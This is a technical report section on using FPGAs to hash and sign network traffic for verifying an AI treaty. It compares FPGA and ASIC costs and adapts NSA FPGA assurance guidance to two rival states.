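Kuon and Rose compiled the same circuits for an Altera Stratix II FPGA and for standard cells, the ready-made gates that most ASIC designers use. Both versions used 90-nanometre processes, though from different foundries. To compare area, Kuon and Rose counted only the parts of the FPGA that each circuit occupied, using areas supplied by Altera, and left out the input and output circuits. To compare power, they ran both versions at 33 MHz, so that each did the same work in the same time.

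Two later studies from the University of Toronto looked at larger designs. Wong, Betz and Rose (2014), in *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design*, compared complete processors on an FPGA with commercial processors that engineers had optimised by hand. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, built the same neural-network circuits both ways. Each figure below is the FPGA's area, delay or power divided by the ASIC's:

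| Study and circuits | Process | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuon and Rose, plain logic | 90 nm for both | 35 (range 17 to 54) | 3.4 to 4.6 | 14 |
| Kuon and Rose, with multipliers and memory | 90 nm for both | 18 | 3.0 to 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Wong and colleagues, processors | 65 nm, or scaled to it | 17 to 27 | 18 to 26 | Not compared |
| Boutros and colleagues, neural networks | FPGA 20 nm, ASIC 28 nm; area scaled to 28 nm | 8.7 | 2.8 to 6.3 | Not compared |

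A chip uses dynamic power when its signals change. It also draws static power, which leaks through its transistors even when nothing happens. Kuon and Rose found that FPGAs drew 87 times as much static power as fixed chips under typical conditions and 5.4 times as much under the worst conditions, but they considered neither figure reliable.

The area ratio understates the difference when speed matters. An FPGA that is 3.4 times slower needs about 3.4 copies of a circuit to keep up with one ASIC copy, so equal performance requires 35 × 3.4 = 119 times the area. Even this figure assumes that the work can be divided perfectly among the copies.

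Wong and colleagues report much longer delays because they compared FPGAs with hand-optimised processors, which are several times faster than standard-cell chips. Their results for individual circuits are more useful for a treaty gateway. Memories, adders and multipliers were only 2 to 7 times as large on the FPGA, but multiplexers (selectors that pick one of several inputs) and memories that search all their entries at once were more than 100 times as large. A gateway has to pick fields out of packet headers and look up each packet's connection. Its designers should therefore store the connections in ordinary memory blocks and calculate each entry's location instead of searching all the entries at once.

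#### Comparing chips of the same generation

A comparison can mislead if one chip uses a newer process. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an encryption circuit designed by a system of AI agents. It runs at 1 GHz on an AMD Kintex UltraScale+ FPGA and at 3.2 GHz in an ASIC layout. But the FPGA is a 16-nanometre chip and the layout uses a 7-nanometre design kit, so part of the difference comes from the smaller transistors. In the neural-network study, the FPGA had the newer process, so its speed disadvantage would probably have been larger if both chips had used the same process.

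Even two ASICs for the same function can be hard to compare. *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA* (2026), a paper on a new signature chip, reports that two earlier chips for the ML-DSA signature standard or its predecessor had 2 and 11.7 times the new design's area. The earlier chips' areas therefore differ almost sixfold, but the paper warns that such figures are unreliable because of different processes and design stages.

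For plain logic such as hashing, the ratios of 35 for area, about 4 for speed and 14 for dynamic power are still reasonable for planning, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a particular circuit.

### Hashing every packet on a 400-gigabit link

The hash function SHA-3-256 takes in 1,088 bits at a time and mixes them in 24 rounds. A circuit that does one round per clock tick at 250 MHz therefore processes

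1,088 × 250 million ÷ 24 ≈ 11.3 gigabits a second.

A link carrying 400 gigabits a second, as many AI servers have, needs 36 such circuits at 11.3 gigabits a second each. Together they would have about 2% of their capacity to spare.

*Scabbard* (2024), a study of hardware for post-quantum encryption, reports about 5,900 lookup tables for a SHA-3 circuit, including the logic for padding and moving data. Thirty-six of these circuits take 212,400 tables. On a 100-gigabit link, nine of them with 53,100 tables could replace 50 of the SHA-256 circuits in the earlier estimates, which take 100,000 tables. SHA-3 therefore hashes almost twice as much data per table.

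These figures are for circuits that load the next block while hashing the current one. If a circuit had to stop hashing to load the next block at 64 bits per tick, each block would take 17 extra ticks. Each circuit's speed would fall to 6.6 gigabits a second, and the link would need 61 circuits.

#### Dividing the data among 36 circuits

Thirty-six circuits cannot hash one long message in parallel, because each step of SHA-3 starts from the previous step's result. So the module has to divide the traffic into separate records and send them to the circuits in turn.

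In the earlier example of a paired module, each record holds 100 packets of 200 bytes, or 160,000 bits, so a new record arrives every 0.4 microseconds. With padding, a record fills 148 blocks, which one circuit processes in 14.2 microseconds. In that time, another 35 records arrive and go to the other 35 circuits, and the first circuit is ready just in time for the next record.

Hashing each packet separately would be less efficient. A 200-byte packet contains 1,600 bits and so needs two blocks, but the second is mostly padding, so the link would need 48 circuits instead of 36. A 64-byte packet fills less than half a block, and a link full of them would need 75. Grouping packets therefore saves logic and also makes it harder to guess a message from its hash.

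#### Fitting the design on a real chip

*Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, a 2024 paper, reports that an Agilex 7 FPGA from Altera has 487,200 adaptive logic modules, Altera's equivalent of lookup tables. One module can sometimes replace two smaller tables, but if each replaces only one, the 36 hash circuits use 44% of the chip. Hashing both directions would use 87%, leaving too little room for wiring and the rest of the gateway, so the states should plan on one chip per direction.

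Memory is a tighter limit than logic. The same chip can store about 23 megabytes, which is plenty for the 36 records in progress. But a gateway that holds packets for 10 milliseconds to hide their timing needs 500 megabytes at 400 gigabits a second. It also needs memory to track connections, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at 200 bytes each, or 40 megabytes for 200,000 connections. A gateway this fast therefore needs separate memory chips, which will hold readable traffic and need the same physical protection as the FPGA. A tap that only monitors traffic doesn't need the large buffer.

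The FPGA itself adds little delay. Authenticating packets took an average of 125 extra clock cycles per FPGA in the *LiHA* network card. At 250 MHz, that is half a microsecond, or 1/20,000 of the 10-millisecond buffer.

#### Hashing a 1% sample

One SHA-3 circuit could handle a 1% sample, which averages 4 gigabits a second. The module would need a short queue in case it picks two records in quick succession. It also has to choose records with a random number that the host cannot predict, or the host could send forbidden data in records it knows will be skipped.

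Sampling works well against bulk theft. A one-terabyte model fills 50 million of these records, of which the module would hash about 500,000. But if a host hides a 256-bit key in a single record, there is a 99% chance that the module will not hash that record. The states should therefore hash everything at the data centre's outer boundary, where small secrets matter, and sample the much heavier traffic between AI servers.

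Baker and colleagues also consider tapping the connections of individual AI chips, which can carry about a terabyte per second. One SHA-3 circuit could hash only 0.14% of that traffic. Getting the data into the FPGA would be harder than hashing it, because the FPGA's transceivers would have to read an AI vendor's proprietary link.

### Power and price beside an AI server

If each SHA-3 circuit draws 0.8 watts, thirty-six draw about 29 watts. The transceivers, other logic and static power might bring the chip's total to 60 watts, but engineers would need to measure the finished design to get a firm figure. At the 14-fold ratio for plain logic, the same hash circuits would draw about 2 watts in an ASIC.

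Sampling reduces the logic a module needs by more than it reduces the power. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (Boutros and Betz, 2023) gives an example in which a filter occupied 2% of an FPGA and 80% of the chip's power was static. A module with one hash circuit instead of 36 would still draw about 30 watts.

Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight AI chips, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so one 60-watt FPGA adds 0.6%. But the server has eight 400-gigabit links for communicating with other servers. The cost of watching them depends on how much the modules hash:

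| Arrangement | FPGAs per server | Power | Share of the server's power | Price at $8,000 per FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash everything in both directions | 16 | 960 W | 9.4% | $128,000 |
| Hash a 1% sample in both directions | 8 | 240 W | 2.4% | $64,000 |

The price is a rough assumption for a large FPGA with fast transceivers, and it excludes circuit boards, memory and optics. It is consistent with the "thousands of dollars" that *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025) gives for a high-performance FPGA. The first arrangement would add more than a third to the price of a server costing about $300,000.

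Microsoft accepted a similar increase in power use for a different purpose. Its Catapult project put an FPGA in every server. Boutros and Betz report that this raised power use by 10% and let the search engine's ranking system handle 95% more work. Those servers had ordinary processors and used far less power than an AI server. A treaty module also gives the host no extra performance.

Placing FPGAs at a data centre's outer boundary would add very little to its power use or cost. A data centre with 200,000 AI chips has 25,000 eight-chip servers, which draw up to 255 megawatts. One hundred gateways with two 60-watt FPGAs each would draw 12 kilowatts, or 0.005% of that. The 200 FPGAs would cost about $1.6 million. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration gateway to cost less than the engineers' time.

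### Encrypting the records

The module may also have to encrypt data, for example when it stores sampled traffic in external memory. The usual method is AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with a calculation that detects changes to the data.

The AES circuit from Krishna and colleagues accepts 128 bits per clock cycle, so it encrypts 128 gigabits a second at 1 GHz. It has 160 substitution tables, which replace each byte with another. Each needs 32 lookup tables, so they use 5,120 before the rest of the cipher is counted. At 250 MHz, which is easier to reach, a 400-gigabit link would need 13 such circuits, or at least 67,000 lookup tables. The AI agents implemented only encryption, so full AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the data, would need several thousand more lookup tables per circuit. The 7-nanometre ASIC version of the cipher could encrypt all of the link's traffic using about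 0.11 square millimetres of chip area.

Fixed blocks can save much of this logic. *DRAB-LOCUS* (Grycel, 2019) describes an AES circuit that processes 7 gigabits a second. It uses 16 memory blocks and 18 arithmetic blocks, so it needs only 909 lookup tables, about a third of the usual amount of logic. But fixed blocks are easier for a foundry to target, so ordinary cells are safer on a chip with enough spare logic.

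### Signing occasional reports

The FPGA's slowness doesn't matter in a gateway that signs one summary a second. To produce an elliptic-curve signature, the circuit multiplies a point on the curve by a secret 256-bit number. This takes about 5,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, each of which breaks down into 256 multiplications of 16-bit pieces. A single multiplier running at 250 MHz could do them all in about 5 milliseconds, or perhaps 10 with the remaining steps. *EthVault* (2025), a cryptocurrency wallet with its own elliptic-curve circuit on an AMD FPGA, shows that the approach is practical.

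ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, needs more space. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), a design for aircraft electronics, averages 6.57 milliseconds per signature on an AMD chip at 300 MHz. It uses about 45,000 lookup tables, 61% of them in two hash circuits. Dedicated designs of similar size are 12 to 62 times faster, but a module that signs once a second gains nothing from the extra speed and would do better with slower, smaller hash circuits.

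A circuit that needs 45,000 lookup tables would not fit on the small FPGAs suggested earlier for holding the key, such as Anlogic's EG4, which has about 20,000. Running ML-DSA in software can also save space. *Zirah* (2026), a signing device, does this on a Cortex-M4, a small processor common in household electronics. A treaty module could run similar software on a processor built from lookup tables, although more slowly.

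ML-DSA's signing time varies however fast the FPGA is, which is a drawback for a treaty. The signer has to discard attempts that might reveal something about the key and try again. *WEPWAWET-CORE* needed 4.49 attempts on average, each lasting 1.46 milliseconds. If the module always waits 150 milliseconds before releasing a signature, the variation reveals nothing and there is time for 100 attempts. The chance that all 100 fail is about 1 in 90 billion.

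The other drawback, which is harder to remove, is that ML-DSA alone cannot guarantee the single valid signature per message that the states need to stop a trojan from leaking the key. The signer can either mix in fresh random numbers or compute every signature in a fixed way, and the verifier accepts both. ML-DSA signatures are also long, at 3,309 bytes in *Zirah* compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

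### Repeating AI training at full speed

FPGAs are a poor choice for rerunning a host's AI computations. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while a large FPGA performs tens of trillions. At 20 trillion each, matching one server with eight H100s would take 400 FPGAs. If each drew 100 watts, together they would use 40 kilowatts, about four times as much as the server. They would cost $3.2 million, or $8,000 each.

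FPGAs are also at a disadvantage against fixed chips of the same generation. Google's first AI chip and Microsoft's FPGA design both used 28-nanometre processes. Boutros and colleagues note that Google's chip had almost 17 times as many multiplying units and ran at 3.5 times the clock speed, which gives it about 60 times the peak capacity. The 8.7-fold area ratio in the table shows a smaller gap because the researchers transferred FPGA designs to an ASIC unchanged. They acknowledge that engineers could make a faster chip by designing for the ASIC from the start.

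Krishna and colleagues describe a circuit that performs attention, one of the main steps in running a language model, at 125 MHz on a 16-nanometre FPGA. It uses 500,619 lookup tables, enough to fill 96% of AMD's KU15P. The AI agents that designed the circuit estimate that it would occupy about 2 square millimetres as a 16-nanometre ASIC.

Vendors can narrow the gap by adding fixed blocks for AI arithmetic. *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi et al., 2023) describes an Intel FPGA with such blocks. But the more of the computation these blocks do, the more the device resembles an ordinary AI chip whose function the manufacturer knows in advance.

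The secure cluster can rerun the challenged records on ordinary AI chips, so the treaty does not need FPGAs for this. FPGAs can guard the cluster's network links, where they only have to hash the data that passes through.

### Paying for extra copies

Duplicate circuits catch some false results, but they can push a design off the chip. The percentages below refer to the Agilex 7:

| Function | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
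|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing a 1% sample of a 400-gigabit link | 5,900 tables (1%) | 11,800 (2%) | 17,700 (4%) |
| ML-DSA signing | 45,000 (9%) | 90,000 (18%) | 135,000 (28%) |
| Hashing one direction of a 100-gigabit link | 53,100 (11%) | 106,200 (22%) | 159,300 (33%) |
| Hashing one direction of a 400-gigabit link | 212,400 (44%) | 424,800 (87%) | 637,200 (131%) |

Triplicating a circuit slightly more than triples the logic because the chip also needs circuits to compare the copies. When Mal-Sarkar and colleagues triplicated a processor, for example, its logic grew 3.5-fold.

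Pairing an American and a Chinese FPGA avoids the space problem because each copy has its own chip. For 100 gateways with one chip per direction, pairing raises the number of large FPGAs from 200 to 400 and adds about $1.6 million and 12 kilowatts. The added cost is small for a data centre that costs billions. But the Chinese FPGA's transceivers are too slow for the usual 400-gigabit links, whose lanes carry 50 or 100 gigabits a second each.

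### When a fixed chip would be cheaper

An ASIC would use about 27 watts less per chip for hashing, which saves 240 kilowatt-hours a year, or $24 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For 200 gateway chips, that is less than $5,000 a year, which would never repay the cost of designing an ASIC.

Hashing all the traffic on every link inside a data centre with 25,000 servers would take 400,000 FPGAs and cost $3.2 billion. Krishna and colleagues, whose company develops AI for chip design, put the cost of developing a new chip at more than $400 million. At that price, ASICs become cheaper than $8,000 FPGAs once they replace about 50,000 of them, ignoring the cost of making the ASICs. A simple hashing chip on an older process might cost $20 million to develop and would break even after replacing 2,500 FPGAs.

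AI is likely to lower that threshold. The agents in *Design Conductor 2.0* took the attention circuit from a research paper to an FPGA layout in about 80 hours. Fixed chips would still need masks, which Krishna and colleagues estimate cost more than $30 million for the newest processes. The states also couldn't change a fixed chip's circuit after manufacture or hide it from the factory. They can afford to pay for these advantages of FPGAs in the few hundred chips at a data centre's boundary, but for hundreds of thousands of internal links they would have to weigh them against billions of dollars.

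## Applying American defence rules for FPGA assurance to two rival states

The US Department of Defense shares part of the treaty partners' problem because it depends on FPGAs from factories it does not control. Its rules for accepting these chips could serve as a first draft of a treaty checklist, but the department wrote them for a single owner that can trust most of its own staff, suppliers and laboratories.

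### From trusted factories to commercial chips

The department buys too few chips to support a modern factory of its own. In the early 2000s it began paying IBM to make sensitive chips in American plants, under what became known as the trusted foundry programme. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, says the programme guarantees access to advanced production even for small orders. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip operations.

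US Defense Department rules require custom military chips to come from accredited suppliers, but an FPGA is a catalogue product that anyone can buy. Military designers still came to rely on FPGAs. The F-35 fighter and the Javelin missile depend on them, according to the Atlantic Council.

The Department of Defense also looked for ways to check chips from factories it could not vouch for. From 2007, the TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme at its research agency, DARPA, paid teams to develop methods of detecting malicious changes. The department reported to Congress on its approach in *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014). Around the same time, Congress ordered it to create the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), which links laboratories of the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

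The NSA drafts JFAC's public guidance. The NSA's *FPGA Level of Assurance 3 Best Practices* (2023), which describes reproducible builds, acknowledges that foreign companies own most of the factories that make FPGAs and that the Defense Department cannot control them.

### Three levels and five characteristics

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sorts military systems by the harm that failure or subversion could do. After a Level 1 failure, essential capabilities remain available. A Level 2 failure has grave consequences, but backups exist. A Level 3 failure may threaten the existence of the US government or spread across many military systems.

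Each level also specifies which attacks the owner must defend against. NSA rates an attack by what it costs the attacker (access, technology and investment) and by how useful it is (value of effect and targetability):

| Characteristic | Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point of entry | One difficult point, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
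| Technology | Publicly available | Proven in research but not on sale | Feasible but not yet developed |
| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the target and the timing | Affects only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | Blind |

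Attacks that are cheap and give the attacker full control are the most likely, so every assurance level covers them. Only Level 3 also covers attacks that are very expensive or hard to control.

The module should meet Level 3. Treaty partners might argue for Level 2, because Baker and colleagues list five other ways to verify an agreement if the modules fail, but Level 2 assumes an attacker who spends at most 50 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $15 million, which a state could easily spend to cheat on an AI treaty.

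Minor parts of the module may need Level 3 too. NSA warns that subverting a simple component that distributes power can be catastrophic. It also forbids giving a networked component a lower level than any other component it shares an unfiltered connection with.

The access ratings show how badly the rules fit a treaty. NSA's definitions count any number of people from a "high-threat country" with access to the supply chain as one easy point of entry. If China is such a country, its whole delegation falls into the category that even Level 1 programmes must guard against. China would presumably rate the American delegation the same way.

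### What NSA means by a blind attack

The NSA calls an attack blind if the attacker has little ability to target it or predict its result. Such an attack may affect a whole family of chips, activate on a preset date, or work without an outside trigger. It also carries a significant risk of discovery.

A defence based on targetability is effective only if it limits the attacker to general and blind attacks. Trimberger's argument leads to the same result, because a factory that has never seen the design can tamper only blindly. At Level 3, however, the owner still has to deal with blind attacks. After studying its own system, it may dismiss those that are of little value and extremely expensive, but not those that are cheap or could do serious damage. NSA adds that the most worrying attacks are typically not the most expensive.

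Blind tampering is more useful against a treaty module than these ratings suggest, because the host can trigger it through ordinary traffic. An attacker could plant a general mechanism for rewriting the configuration and choose its target only after the states publish their logic. In NSA's terms, this is a weakness planted for later use, which Level 2 already covers. The states should therefore not dismiss an attack just because it was blind at manufacture.

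### The ten threats as an acceptance checklist

The Level 3 guide lists about 75 measures, with many repeats, under ten threats. Some would work in a treaty almost unchanged. Others rely on American institutions, and the states would have to replace them:

| Threat | Measures that transfer | Measures that need a joint substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A known weakness in the chip or software | Searching public databases; avoiding brand-new and discontinued models | Warnings from US government databases |
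| 2. A malicious counterfeit chip | Random sampling, imaging and identity checks | Authorized distributors; approved carriers |
| 3. Tampering during circuit design | Separate design and test teams; reproducible builds; equivalence checks | Cleared staff; classified networks |
| 4. Tampering during assembly or key loading | Independent checks of the wiring and the loaded file | Key loading in a classified or accredited facility |
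| 5. A trojan in a ready-made circuit block | Readable source code; two reviewers | Cleared reviewers; JFAC's earlier reviews |
| 6. A swapped bitstream | Authentication at every load | Keys held by the programme; methods the department has evaluated |
| 7. A tampered copy of the compiler | Separately obtained copies on isolated computers | Authorized distributors; cleared staff |
| 8. A chip family altered during its design | None | Evaluation by JFAC, which has no joint equivalent yet |
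| 9. A tampered ready-made circuit board | Independent checks of every board | A trusted defence contractor |
| 10. A compiler altered at the vendor | Equivalence checks; an isolated network | JFAC's help with difficult checks |

Several of the measures that transfer would fill gaps in the procedure for two delegations. Reviewers must trace every function in the source code to a written requirement and reject any function without one. They also measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, and explain every part the tests miss, since a trojan could hide there.

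During assembly, the programme sends the configuration file separately to the people who load it and the people who check it, so that one person cannot corrupt both copies. The programme clears the memory chip before loading the file, and NSA recommends filling the whole chip so that no space remains for a second file. The checkers also try test files with the wrong keys to confirm that the FPGA rejects them.

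NSA recommends permanently disabling the chip's test port, but delegations may need that port to read the configuration back during treaty inspections. They should disconnect it between visits instead.

#### Checking that a chip is the same chip

Level 3 programmes must be able to confirm each chip's identity. Many newer FPGAs contain a private key that nobody can read out. The programme sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the programme checks the signature with a public key from the vendor. This exposes a counterfeit from another factory, but it does not protect against a hostile vendor, who can supply valid keys for a special batch.

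For chips without such a key, NSA recommends a temporary circuit called a soft physically unclonable function. A common design contains pairs of identical logic loops. Tiny manufacturing differences make one loop in each pair run faster, so comparing their speeds gives one bit, and the pattern of bits varies from chip to chip. The programme records the pattern and erases the circuit. It can reload the circuit years later and compare the new pattern with the recorded one.

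This test suits a treaty well because the delegations can run it themselves on the day they draw the chips. If the circuit makes 256 one-bit comparisons, and heat and ageing change 5% of the results, the original chip will differ from its record in about 13 bits and a different chip in about 128. If inspectors reject any chip that differs in more than 60 bits, an ordinary replacement has less than one chance in a million billion of passing. To pass, an attacker would need a chip that detects the test circuit and reproduces the recorded pattern. The test cannot show that the original chip was sound.

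#### Inspecting one chip layer by layer

NSA also requires physical inspection of a random sample, but programmes need to take only one chip apart layer by layer and compare it with the vendor's layout or a reference chip. This can reveal a change made to every chip. To find a trojan in only some of them, the treaty laboratories would need the larger samples calculated earlier.

NSA suggests testing an outside laboratory by secretly adding chips with known faults to its sample. If the laboratory fails to report them, it may be careless or corrupt. Each state could test its own laboratory this way, but the method would reveal little about the honesty of a rival's laboratory, which could hide its own government's trojan and still report every other fault.

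### Replacing clearances, distributors and programme keys

#### Cleared staff

A security clearance means that a government trusts someone with its secrets. A rival state has no reason to be reassured by that, and may trust a cleared official even less than an ordinary engineer.

Even NSA does not fully rely on clearances. Level 3 programmes must assume that at least one cleared insider is working for an adversary, and possibly several together, so they have independent teams repeat or check important work. NSA's *FPGA Level of Assurance 2 Best Practices* (2023) covers the same ten threats but allows for only one such insider.

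Each state in a treaty can rely only on its own teams, so two delegations do not give either state the protection of two independent teams. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of corrupting any one team. An American programme with two independent teams has a 0.25% chance that both are corrupt. In a treaty with one team per state, the United States has to assume that the Chinese team would approve any tampering that helps China, so it is protected only by its own team and the risk is 5%. To get the same protection as the American programme, each state needs two teams of its own, or four in total.

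#### Authorized distributors

The department's list of authorized distributors helps its programmes avoid counterfeits, but buying through them may reveal a treaty buyer's identity. NSA recognises the danger of targeting and encourages programmes to use several sources. For a treaty, the joint random draw and storage under both states' seals are better safeguards. NSA already recommends numbered seals for shipments, so the delegations would only have to add a second set.

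#### Keys held by the programme

An American programme keeps its signing keys in a protected device that it controls. The joint signing rules described earlier would replace this arrangement. The department's evaluation of an FPGA's signature check also needs a substitute, so each state should either test the check itself or rely on its listening chip.

### The chip family that its own designers altered

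The rules for threat 8 are the hardest to adapt. In this threat, someone at the vendor, or an intruder in its network, adds a malicious function or a weakness to the design of the FPGA itself. Every chip then matches the official layout, so inspectors have no sound version to compare them with. NSA calls the search for such a function "near impossible" and warns that no practical amount of evaluation can rule one out.

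The only measure listed is to engage JFAC, which asks programmes to report which FPGAs they use and what for, so that it can examine the most important families first. It then shares its findings at several classification levels.

China could not rely on JFAC's evaluations. NSA is one of JFAC's laboratories and also spies on foreign governments, so it would have a reason to keep quiet about a weakness in a chip bound for a Chinese data centre. The United States would have the same objection to a Chinese evaluation.

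A neutral laboratory would need specialists whom both states trust and access to the vendors' layouts. The US defence department's rules would make the laboratory's findings hard to use, because a Level 3 programme must perform or oversee reviews itself rather than rely on an outside party's, even for a ready-made circuit block.

If an American FPGA is paired with a Chinese one, each state has to satisfy itself only about its own country's chip, because one sound chip is enough to stop a false record. The United States can ask JFAC to evaluate the AMD chip, China can ask its own institutes about the Pango one, and neither has to accept the other's verdict. Pairing does not prevent leaks, so the host would still need its filter and shielding.

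### What outside reviewers found

In 2022 a congressional committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the department's methods. She assembled 27 experts from government, industry and universities. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, Coleman (2023) reported that JFAC lacked the resources and structure to help programmes assess the risk from individual components, and that many programmes did not know what its laboratories could do. She also found that the national security community lacked the tools, standards and workforce to deal fully with the most advanced chips.

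The panel found that the trusted foundry programme mainly protects secrets. It assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice prevents tampering. In March 2023 the programme covered chips down to 12 nanometres, with no plan to go smaller, and the department bought most of its chips outside it.

The department was also developing a newer method that checks a foundry's production records for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay in processing a batch, for example, might have given someone a chance to tamper. In a pilot project, two foundries handed over the requested data, but the project did not include FPGAs and tested only Level 1. The method also depends on accurate records, which a foundry helping its government cheat could falsify.

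The panel concluded that chips are least vulnerable to attack during mask and wafer production, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter them there without detection. It rated the risk of tampering high in design, packaging, testing and configuration. This weakens the case for FPGAs, whose main advantage is protection against the foundry. But the panel was considering an adversary who has to deceive the manufacturer. In a treaty, the adversary may be the manufacturer's own government, and the engineers who would otherwise detect the change may have made it themselves.

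Moving the design work to a later stage can still be an advantage. The panel observed that the department has the most influence over the stages with the greatest risk. With an FPGA, the two states design and configure the treaty logic themselves, and each can watch the other do both.

One military project used a similar idea in a new custom chip for GPS receivers. Its developers argued that the chip would reveal no military features until the owner set it up after manufacture. This argument helped them get access to commercial foundries, although the approvals took more than two years. JFAC was supposed to receive the complete design, but licensing disputes kept some circuit blocks out of the files, which limited JFAC's ability to rebuild and verify the chip. Treaty partners should secure the source code of every block before they choose a design.

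Coleman also reported that no known department programme had made chips with the aim of reducing risk regardless of cost. There is therefore little public evidence of what the strictest measures could achieve. JFAC may have better evidence, but it classifies some of its findings.

### Revisions since 2023 and a Chinese counterpart

According to *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, NSA's list of its reports, the Level 3 guide for FPGAs is still the first version, from June 2023. NSA updated the Level 1 guide and the catalogue of threats in May 2024. In January 2025 it added *DoD Microelectronics: Field Programmable Gate Array Security Guidance*, which covers the security features of commercial FPGAs.

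The Level 3 guide predates the published attack on signature checks in AMD's UltraScale+ chips. It cites the earlier break of the 7-series and tells programmes to look for known weaknesses, so a careful programme should find the newer one. But a vulnerable chip could pass a treaty checklist that copied only the guide's signature requirement.

In August 2026 the NSA extended its guidance to custom chips. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* describes a catalogue of threats in 18 categories and a guide for Level 1, the first of three planned guides. The chip company Rambus says that programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add other checks where those suppliers do not cover the whole process. The new catalogue would be useful if the states made their own open FPGA, because they would then have to protect the chip's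 design and manufacture as well as the logic they load.

Chinese state engineers study the same problems. *Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* (2025) is a review by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, the Beijing Microelectronics Technology Institute and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state company that builds rockets and satellites. Because it is an academic review, negotiators would still need to learn from the Chinese government what it would require before accepting a chip. If China's rules are secret, its delegation could propose individual measures without revealing their source.

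### Acceptance by two owners

Level 3 covers the purchase, programming and first installation of an FPGA. The programme has to decide how to protect the finished system. That may be reasonable for a weapon on an American base, but a treaty module spends years in a building that belongs to a possible attacker. The checklist would need a second part covering the enclosure, the power supply, joint visits and the removal of the module.

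The guide also does not cover an owner that must protect its data from a partner. The treaty checklist should include tests for the leaks the host fears, such as messages hidden in the timing of hashes. An inspecting state might consider these tests unnecessary, so the host should have the right to insist on them.

The American rules let a programme accept some risks on its own judgement. If it finds a weakness in a chip, it can choose another chip, wait for the vendor to fix the weakness or decide that the danger is insignificant. When two rival states own the module, one could call a weakness insignificant in order to exploit it. Each state should therefore sign every item on the checklist separately before a module enters service.

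A state could also abuse this right by refusing to sign without good reason. The rules could require it to name the test that failed and give the other state enough detail to repeat the test. That would work for a faulty board or a mismatched file, but not for threat 8, where a state may strongly suspect a problem and have no test to prove it. So before the states buy any FPGAs, each should be free to reject a foreign model without giving a reason.

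Acceptance of a module should not be permanent. The NSA advises programmes to review their protections after a change of supplier, a new release of the design software or the discovery of a weakness. A treaty could adopt the same list, let either state start a review, and set a deadline after which the inspecting state may stop accepting the module's records.
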